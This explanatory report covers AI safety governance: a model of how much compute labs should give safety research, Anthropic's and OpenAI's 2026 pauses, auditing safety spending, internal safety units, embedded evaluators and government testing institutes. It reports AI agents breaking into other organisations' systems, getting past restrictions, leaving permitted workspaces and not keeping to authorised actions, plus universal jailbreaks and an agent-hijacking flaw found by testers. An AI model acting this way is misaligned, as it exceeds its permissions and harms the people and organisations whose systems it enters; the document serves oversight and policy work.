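Gan's model is the first to compare the two sources directly. It follows one company from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the company's compute doubles every six months. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator then decides how to change this split to try to prevent a permanent loss of human control over AI.

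At any moment, the chance per month of that catastrophe is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is how capable the models are, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first part, h, is the danger of having models this capable around for a month. The second, k, is the danger of each further step up, however long the step takes. Slower research leaves the danger of the steps as it is but adds months at each level. Safety knowledge reduces both parts in the same proportion. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

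Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25 percent. A company gains some safety knowledge just by watching the models it has already released. Only half of the learning depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns, so nearly tripling safety's share of compute, from 5 to 14.8 percent, speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

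Taking chips from customers reduces their service but doesn't change when new models arrive. Taking them from capability research delays new models. Halving the research share, for example, delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous model appears, but it also prolongs exposure to the models that already exist. Under Gan's assumptions, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the added exposure, and taking a percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than taking a point from customers.

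That delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for both better models and more compute. Once the company finishes its capability research, the chips used for it are free, and if customers can use all of them, their share of compute rises to 95 percent. Under a policy that had cut that share to 35.2 percent, the service would become 64 percent more valuable, since Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of compute. Delaying a gain that large loses more value than taking the safety compute from customers now. If customers can't use the freed chips, their share only returns to 45 percent, the value rises by 13 percent, and delay loses little. Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good when the value rises by 34 percent, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5 percent after the research is finished. If the share would be higher than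 that, customers should give up the compute, and if it would be lower, capability research should contribute as well.

Under every policy in the table, customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if it starts at 75% | If it starts at 25% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed, 5% of compute for safety | 75% | 25% |
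| 14.8% for safety throughout, from customers | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Most of the safety compute early, from customers | 51.0% | 13.8% |
| Early, and also from capability research, if customers cannot use freed chips | 50.1% | 13.4% |

The third policy starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the time models are halfway to the endpoint. It removes nearly half of the total danger in both columns. Timing matters more here than where the compute comes from. Making the same sacrifice earlier lowers the risk by almost seven percentage points, while allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by less than one more. Knowledge gained early protects against all later dangers, and customers lose less when the company takes chips from them early, because the models are still weaker and the company has fewer chips.

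### What changes the answer

All these figures describe one author's conditional scenario. Gan presents them as the consequences of certain risk judgements, not as estimates of the real chance of catastrophe. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the result.

The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends most on how effective safety research is. Gan sets this by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, which is generous for a year of research. In a test where safety research was only a quarter as productive and the underlying danger was unchanged, the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 97.9 percent, and giving safety 14.5 percent of compute lowered it only to 96.8 percent. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI has overtaken the best experts. If it continues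 at full strength afterwards, the same policy leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. So if safety research is slow, or the most capable systems stay dangerous, a larger safety share alone is unlikely to help much.

Whether customers or capability research should give up compute depends heavily on how much of the total capability research uses. The starting risk doesn't affect the threshold, and the length of the period hardly does. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, each point taken from it causes so little delay that it should contribute whatever customers can use. If it uses less than 42 percent, customers should give up compute even when they have no use for the freed chips. Customers who have already lost a lot of compute miss the next chip more, so once the permitted loss of service passes about 30 percent, capability research is the better source in either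 case. The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value for customers, which Gan assumed rather than measured.

Companies fall on both sides of these lines. Anthropic's accounts show that paying customers took at most 27 percent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more went to research, internal use and free users, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. That is plausible, but research alone could still be below the 64 percent line. The same calculation for 2025 gives 62 percent, just below that line. Outside estimates for OpenAI fell from about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. A law specifying where companies must take extra safety compute from could be out of date within a year.

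The advice to do safety work early is more robust, but there is a serious case for waiting. It may be better to save the compute if researchers can learn far more from stronger models, or if those models can do the safety research themselves. This was more or less the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In Gan's model, waiting can make sense only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the period. AI that does most of a researcher's work might well achieve that, but a company that relied on it would be leaving the safety of later models to models it did not yet trust.

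### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Both companies moved resources after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. In August, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to alignment and security. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, and some can teach it skills such as hacking.

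OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training that prepares its newest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI linked the pause to its models' break-in at Hugging Face, Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. After another agent got past its restrictions in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

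In Gan's terms, Anthropic's staff move took resources from serving customers, since the engineers had been building products for them, while the pauses took resources from capability research. Product engineers are not trained alignment researchers, but much of the work after a break-in is fixing access controls and monitoring software. They can start on that immediately, so moving them is quicker than hiring.

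A pause moves compute to safety only if the company uses the freed chips for safety experiments. If it uses them to serve customers, the pause gains only time, which helps only if somebody uses it to learn. In Gan's model, slowing capability research by itself makes people *less* safe when safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, because the company then spends longer with dangerous models and learns little. A company that announces a pause should therefore also announce how it will use the chips and staff during the pause, and what conditions must be met before it ends. OpenAI did part of this in September, when it said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

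Anthropic's share-offering documents describe both delays for safety and competitive pressure to keep releasing models. In the public version of 26 October, Anthropic says it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports. The company also says it has delayed releases, or limited who could use a new model at first, so that safety measures could keep up. But in an earlier draft, it tells investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft adds that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that its returns are unclear. The draft does not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety.

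Mowshowitz thinks the public filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also points out that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own, but will commit to a lasting slowdown in developing its models only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this, since a careful company that falls behind may leave the lead to a less careful one. Gan's model accounts for the same worry by capping every delay at 12 months, roughly the time a rival might need to catch up. But competition is a much better reason to refuse a year's delay than a short one. The policies that did best in the model under the two-month sacrifice caused delays of only about half a month, and both companies paused for weeks on their own during the summer.

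### Why a safety share is hard to measure

On 17 September Anthropic published the first figure for its own safety share, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. From 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety. This is much lower than the 20 percent OpenAI promised or the third that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for, but the three figures measure different things. OpenAI's was a share of all its compute at one date, and the Bengio and Hinton figure was a share of research budgets. If all compute not used to serve paying customers counted as research, safety's share of Anthropic's total compute would be a little over 4 percent. On the company's reported spending of $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, that comes to roughly $400 million. This estimate is uncertain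 because it relies on one week of data, and it leaves out salaries.

News reports of a single post disagree about what Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports a second figure, that safety took about 12 percent of the compute for research driven by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12 percent as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. Ghaffary describes the whole range of 6 to 12 percent as "safety monitoring", a narrower activity than safety research. Most reports agree with Mint, so its version is probably right. If so, the figures suggest that safety took a larger share of compute in AI-driven research than in Anthropic's research as a whole.

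By counting more kinds of work as safety, a company can report a higher safety share of its research chips without doing any more safety research. Suppose that, of every 100 research chips, 6 are used for work that only makes models safer, 10 for work that makes them both safer and more capable, and 4 for protecting the company's secrets from theft. The company could report a safety share of 6, 16 or 20 percent, depending on whether it counts the first group, the first two or all three.

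Work that serves both safety and capability, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, is the hardest to classify because it is often good safety work. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic classed work as capability research when it served both aims equally, which makes its 6 percent figure for safety conservative. A company that classed such work as safety research might report several times as much and be equally honest about its method, so the two figures would not be comparable.

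The distinction also affects how much the compute improves safety. Gan compared 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works to estimate how much a regulator would lose by fixing the shares before knowing which set was true. For the two-month sacrifice, the loss was at most 0.15 percentage points of risk as long as safety work did not also speed up capability research. When it did, the loss was as much as 5.9 points. In those cases, the extra safety compute causes less delay and burdens customers less than expected, so a regulator who knew this could have asked for more of it. Anyone setting a minimum share would therefore benefit from finding out how much safety work also advances capability research.

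The simplest way to account for ordinary security is to report it on a separate line from safety spending. Any company with valuable software protects it from theft, so an AI company would need security even if its models were harmless. But a thief who steals a dangerous model can also remove its safeguards, so security is partly a safety measure.

Monitoring can raise safety's share of compute in a way that looks like progress. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software checked each of their actions before it took effect, making more than a billion decisions that month. If the company counts the compute for those checks as safety, its safety total rises whenever it gives agents more capability research to do. The extra checks are necessary, but they offset a danger that the extra work creates.

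### What an outside auditor could check

Outsiders can already estimate an AI company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates it for five frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and includes compute used for both research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds that the compute a developer uses can differ from what it owns, because some developers mostly rent. An auditor could therefore compare a company's claimed total with its cloud providers' bills. Those providers can usually also tell whether a job is training a model or serving customers.

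The auditor would need access to the company to separate safety research from capability research. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and to let them monitor figures such as the 6 percent. The evaluators may find few records to work from. Anthropic tells investors that it manages its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". To produce its July figure, staff labelled that week's work as well as they could.

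A company could fix this by labelling each large job as safety, capability or both when it starts. The auditor could then take a random sample of jobs, read what each was for, and classify them without seeing the company's labels. If the auditor's labels often differed from the company's, the auditor could correct the total. The sample should cover a whole quarter, because a company could pick a flattering week if it were allowed to choose. The auditor could also follow up on past announcements by checking whether reassigned engineers are still doing safety work six months later and which jobs ran on chips freed by a pause. The company would not have to publish its research secrets for any of these checks.

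Current agreements require much less. Under the White House accord of September 2026, independent auditors assess whether a company's internal controls work. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research or specify whether that compute should come from customers or capability research. An auditor could therefore find that all of a company's controls work even if the company had halved the share of its compute that goes to safety.

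Even a correct share would measure only the resources that go into safety work. A company could double it by running wasteful experiments, and a team that found a way to test models with fewer resources would appear to be doing less. Gan suggests also measuring how much a given piece of safety work reduces the assessed danger, which nobody can yet do precisely. Until they can, an auditor could ask which of the safety team's findings led the company to change a model, delay a release or drop a training method. The auditor could also ask how many of the team's requests for compute the company refused, a question OpenAI's Superalignment team could have answered long before its leaders resigned.

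## Setting up a safety unit inside a company

A safety team with plenty of chips and staff can still have no influence on which models the company releases. Its influence depends on what it may examine, whom it reports to, whether it can delay a release, who can overrule it, and who controls its budget and its members' jobs.

### What the unit may examine

A company first has to decide how severe a harm must be for the unit to deal with it. OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. An accident that killed 500 people would meet only the second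 threshold, so teams other than the safety unit would have to deal with the risk.

The two frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The legal framework also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. A unit with a short list can test each risk thoroughly, but someone else must then be responsible for the rest.

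A safety unit needs authority over training, testing and use inside the company, as well as over releases. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before any release, so a unit that only reviews releases would have had no say in that test.

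### Advising, delaying and overruling

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the test results and safeguards for each important release and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, then decides and may accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's safety decisions. OpenAI created it in May 2024, and its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. It became an independent committee that September under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, but the full board can reverse the committee's decisions.

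A safety unit that can only advise has to persuade the people who want to launch, and they can ignore it with little consequence if nobody else learns of the disagreement. Giving the unit a permanent veto makes a few safety specialists responsible for the whole business, so executives have a strong reason to appoint people who will never use it. The power to delay a launch for a fixed time seems better than either, because it gives the unit time to finish a test or repair a fault and leaves the final decision to the board.

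The unit also needs a way to reach the board without going through the executives it disagrees with. If it reports to the head of product, the person responsible for a launch settles any dispute about it. The chief executive has a wider view but faces the same commercial pressure.

Executives can undo all these powers if they control the safety unit's jobs and budget. OpenAI's executives appoint the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms and decide what resources safety work gets. A member who recommends too many delays may not get another term. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* adds that OpenAI's 2025 framework didn't name the members, so outsiders could not have noticed if OpenAI had replaced them. In banking, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards, advises that a bank should remove its chief risk officer only with the board's prior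 approval and should generally disclose the removal. An AI company could adopt the same rule for the head of its safety unit and let a board committee set the unit's budget.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows why this protection matters. The company fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had broken rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Korbak and Balesni believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

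All three then wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within their jobs and that OpenAI was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation. They warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is confidential. If a board committee had been required to approve such dismissals, it could at least have examined the evidence beforehand.

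### The three lines of defence

Banks and other large firms often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The people who run a risky activity must control its risks, a separate group sets limits and challenges the people running the activity, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

At a frontier developer, the research and product teams would be the first line of defense, because they train and launch the models, and the safety unit would be the second. For example, if a product team adds a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, the safety unit tries to get past it. An auditor checks that the unit tested the same version customers will receive and that nobody softened the unit's report.

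OpenAI's arrangements only partly fit this model. According to OpenAI, its Preparedness team studies and tests for dangerous capabilities, and under an early version of the framework it also gathered recommendations for safeguards. A team that does both can end up judging its own advice. The advisory group and the board committee provide oversight, but OpenAI mentions only legal and compliance reviews in its legal framework, not an internal audit department.

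In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security, because responsibilities had become unclear and risk staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. An AI company would repeat the mistake if all three groups depended on the same chief executive for their budgets and promotions.

### Arrangements at five companies

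The formal powers in this table come from policies that the companies published between 2023 and 2025. Some have changed since.

| Company | Who decides | Check on the decision | A known case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Board committee can delay; board can reverse | Rushed tests of GPT-4o in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board; a trust can appoint most directors | Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 |
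| Google DeepMind | Google's executives | Internal councils approve safety plans | Late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 |
| Meta | A leadership team | No independent body with a veto | Plan in 2025 to automate most product risk reviews |
| xAI | Management, with named "risk owners" | No independent body with a veto | Grok 4 released in 2025 without a safety report |

OpenAI released GPT-4o before its board's safety committee was independent. Employees told the Washington Post that they had about a week to finish the safety tests, and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. It is hard to tell how much difference the committee has made since then, because its chair, Zico Kolter, declined in 2025 to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release.

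Anthropic gives more authority to one person, its responsible scaling officer. The officer decided jointly with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Co-founder Jared Kaplan has held the role since 2024, but he is also the chief science officer, so he oversees risks that his own side of the company creates. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people build weapons. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet, so that it no longer covered some threats from its own employees.

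Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, acts more slowly. It can choose a majority of the directors, and its appointees include the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who joined the board in 2025. But it can't block a particular model, so it protects better against a board that neglects safety for years than against a single bad decision that is about to be made.

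When tests show that a model is close to a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind's councils review and approve the plan for dealing with it. On paper, this is a stronger check than OpenAI's advisory group, although the council members are Google's own staff. The councils did not ensure that the public was informed on time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later, which led British politicians to accuse the company of breaking promises it made in Seoul.

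Meta's leadership team can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a release. xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes risk owners responsible for particular dangers. Both arrangements make clear who should act, but neither gives an independent person the right to stop a launch.

### When companies close or merge safety teams

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AI that matches people at most work. Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI supported his decision and moved the other members to different teams.

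In February 2026 OpenAI also closed its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, its chief futurist. Critics saw a pattern of closures that began with the Superalignment team. Their concern is reasonable, but neither of these later teams could delay a release, so closing them removed no formal check. The company did lose people whose main job was to raise questions nobody else had time for.

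Meta said it split up its Responsible AI team in 2023 to bring the staff closer to its products. Most of them joined the group building generative AI. Safety specialists on a product team see a design early, when it is easier to change. They also understand the product better than a committee that reads about it shortly before launch.

Safety specialists placed in product teams report to a manager who usually wants to launch on time and who decides their pay and promotion. Specialists spread across ten teams may also miss a danger that arises only when two products work together. A company can get most of the benefits of both embedded specialists and a separate unit by leaving the safeguards to the product teams and keeping a small separate unit to test those safeguards. A company that closes a separate unit should say who takes over each of the unit's duties.

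### Anthropic's new policy in February 2026

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the promise, the company now publishes plans for improving its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

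Anthropic's main argument is again that if a careful company paused, less careful ones would take the lead. It would also lose influence over the industry and access to the most advanced models for its research. But several companies with similar models could all reason this way, and then none would pause. The change also weakens the scaling officer, who could once point to a rule but must now win an argument about how far ahead the company is.

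OpenAI has a similar exception with more conditions. It may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But it must announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. It is better to admit that a promise has limits than to abandon it in a crisis, as Anthropic's supporters could argue, but Anthropic could have made and kept an honest promise to delay for a few weeks whatever competitors did.

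Outsiders can check the risk reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report, covering the section on risks from AI that automates AI research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version along the lines discussed in the review. A reviewer can correct a company's reasoning this way without power over what the company releases.

### Outside evaluators who work inside the company

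In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in full in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. In the White House accord, other large companies made a looser pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

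Anthropic was the first company to give outside evaluators internal access similar to its employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 15 October the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a third-party evaluator. The team's six members use Anthropic's hardware and offices (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

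OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal, as shown by the announcements from two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can speak to freely |
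| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | Narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and its pilot lasts only six weeks, starting in early December. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that such work has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

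Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the promise has not been met. That seems right. Apollo's six people will have four months inside the company, whereas the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people.

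Some of the terms also make interference easier to see. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know where evidence is missing.

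Independence is harder to secure. Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. The lack of authority is the most serious problem, because METR can't give itself the legal powers that bank supervisors have. It can reduce the worry about social ties by publishing its evidence.

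Financial ties between a company and its evaluators can also create a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy that is also one of its evaluators, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose a valuable partner if it wrote a harsh report. Transluce avoids this conflict by taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but someone else then has to fund the work.

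None of these agreements, as described publicly, lets an evaluator delay a release. OpenAI's board committee can delay a release, so the most useful provision may be the one that gives the committee Transluce's unredacted findings, though it only helps if the findings arrive before the launch.

### A release decision under commercial pressure

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general alleged a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on that allegation. The following invented case shows how a company can put growth ahead of safety without anyone breaking a rule.

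Three days before a company plans to launch a new AI agent, a tester finds that the agent left its permitted workspace in 2 of 400 trials. The safety unit needs 14 days to find and repair the cause. The launch would earn $20 million a day, so waiting would cost $280 million. The unit estimates a 5 percent chance that the fault would lead to a break-in causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $500 million. The delay is therefore worthwhile for society as a whole. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, so it has a financial incentive to launch on schedule.

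Suppose the unit can only advise. It recommends the delay, and the head of product replies that 2 in 400 is a low rate and that a competitor is launching next week. The chief executive accepts the risk and launches on Thursday. By the time the board committee reads about the disagreement in its next report, thousands of customers are using the agent.

Now suppose the unit can delay a release by 14 days, and only the board committee can lift the delay, with written reasons that outside evaluators may read. The chief executive then has to convince people who aren't responsible for the sales target. He also has a reason to compromise. He might launch on Thursday without the agent's ability to act on the internet, and add that ability after the repair. If he earns half the expected revenue in the meantime, the delay costs $140 million.

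The unit could also be too cautious. If the chance of a break-in were 1 percent, the expected damage would be $100 million, and even the compromise would cost more than it saved. A unit that isn't accountable for lost revenue may delay too often. The committee should therefore have to approve any extension and record how often delays uncover a real fault.

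## Setting up a government institute to test AI models

Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can see only what the companies agree to show them. A government could give its own testers legal powers over every developer, secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, and money that doesn't come from the companies they test. Few governments have done all of this. Of the three main testing bodies, only the European Union's AI Office can compel a company to provide access to a model, while the British and American bodies rely on the company's consent.

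### From access to a published report

An institute begins by agreeing with a developer on which version of a model its testers may use, for how long, and what they may say about the results. In the simplest arrangement, testers send requests over the internet as a customer would, and the model stays on the developer's computers. Testers learn more from a version without safeguards, because they can't measure a model's knowledge of a virus if it refuses to discuss it. If the developer describes the filters around the model, testers don't have to spend days guessing how they work.

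The testers then look for dangerous capabilities. For hacking, they can build a practice network with deliberate weaknesses and give the model a goal, such as copying a file from a protected machine. They count the steps it completes and compare its progress with that of human experts. Biology is harder to test because testers can't ask a model to help make a real weapon. Instead, they use harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, or they give one group of novices an AI model and another group only a search engine. Researchers call the difference between the two groups' results "uplift".

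The results depend on how many attempts the testers make. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts at a task, a test with one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Rare misbehaviour is even easier to miss. If an agent behaves well in all of 300 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an agent that carried out a million tasks a day would misbehave in 10,000 of them. Testers can narrow this uncertainty only by running more trials, which takes compute and time.

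They also need to see how an agent reached its result. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent may make a huge mistake in the process and still book the right flight, and a tester who checks only the booking won't notice. Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, so two institutes could both say they tested an agent when they had measured quite different things.

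Safeguards need separate tests, in which specialists try to make the protected version of a model give dangerous help. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British institute said it had found one in every system it had tested. This took its experts about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. That is a large improvement, but a skilled attacker could still do it in about a working day.

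After the tests, the institute reports to the developer, which can fix any flaws before anyone exploits them. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker control that computer remotely and pose as the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

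Ministers receive a different report, which can include secret information about groups that might want to use the model. They can warn hospitals and banks, or ask the developer to wait. In Britain and the United States, a test result alone doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. The institute may also publish its methods and overall results, usually without details that would help an attacker.

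### The choices a government has to make

Ministers can create an institute by their own decision or ask the legislature for a law. A ministerial decision is much quicker. Britain went from a taskforce with a new safety remit to an institute in about five months, while in the EU more than five years passed between the proposal for the AI Act and the date the Commission could first fine makers of advanced models under it. But a later government can reverse a ministerial decision just as quickly, and without a law the testers have no legal right to see anything. It makes sense to start with a decision and then legislate while several parties still support the institute.

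A government also has to decide where to place the institute. Inside a ministry, the institute's leaders can reach a minister quickly, but the minister can also redirect their work at short notice. A security agency has secret intelligence and well-protected computers, but it publishes little, and many academic scientists would rather not work there. A standards agency has a reputation for neutral measurement but usually has little influence in a crisis.

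A government setting up an institute has to decide whether the people who test models should also enforce rules. Car safety suggests that one body can do both. According to the Associated Press, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets American safety standards. But its testers can buy a car from a dealer, while AI testers need the developer's help to examine a model before its release. Developers may share less with testers who could fine them. On the other hand, a tester without any power may find the same fault in successive models and be unable to do anything about it.

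Pay affects who will do the work. Senior technical staff earn about $126,000 to $175,000 a year at the British institute and $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office, though EU staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, which narrows the gap in take-home pay. Ordinary American federal salaries stop a little below $200,000. Frontier developers can pay several times as much once shares are included, so no government can compete with them on pay alone. Governments can offer unusual access, a public purpose, and a salary high enough to live on in London or Washington.

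How much compute an institute needs depends on how it accesses models. When testers use a model over the internet, most of the computing happens on the developer's chips, but testers need their own chips for models that anyone can download and for their own research. If one attempt at a long hacking exercise costs $100 in computing time, running 20 exercises 50 times each would cost $100,000 for a single model. An institute with $80 million a year could afford this, but one with $10 million would have to limit how often it ran such tests.

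Access to a model before release is of little use if testers get it too late to finish their tests and have problems fixed. If testing takes ten working days and fixing problems takes another five, testers who receive the model a week before launch will finish after the public has it. The period of up to 30 days in the American executive order on advanced AI would leave enough time for both, provided the company gives testers the version it intends to release.

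Finally, the government has to choose how freely the institute may publish. If the institute reports that a model is unusually good at finding flaws in banking software, criminals could learn which model to use. But if it publishes nothing, other scientists can't correct its methods and the public can't tell whether it is doing its job. The institute can avoid most of this conflict by publishing its methods and scores after the developer has had time to make repairs, and keeping the attack instructions secret. Someone still has to set the deadline for repairs, and a minister who dislikes the finding would be a poor choice because they could use the deadline to delay publication.

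### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of the 2023 taskforce and is still part of DSIT, so it is not a separate legal entity. Its staff are civil servants, and ministers set its budget and remit. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make the institute more independent of ministers, but no such law has followed.

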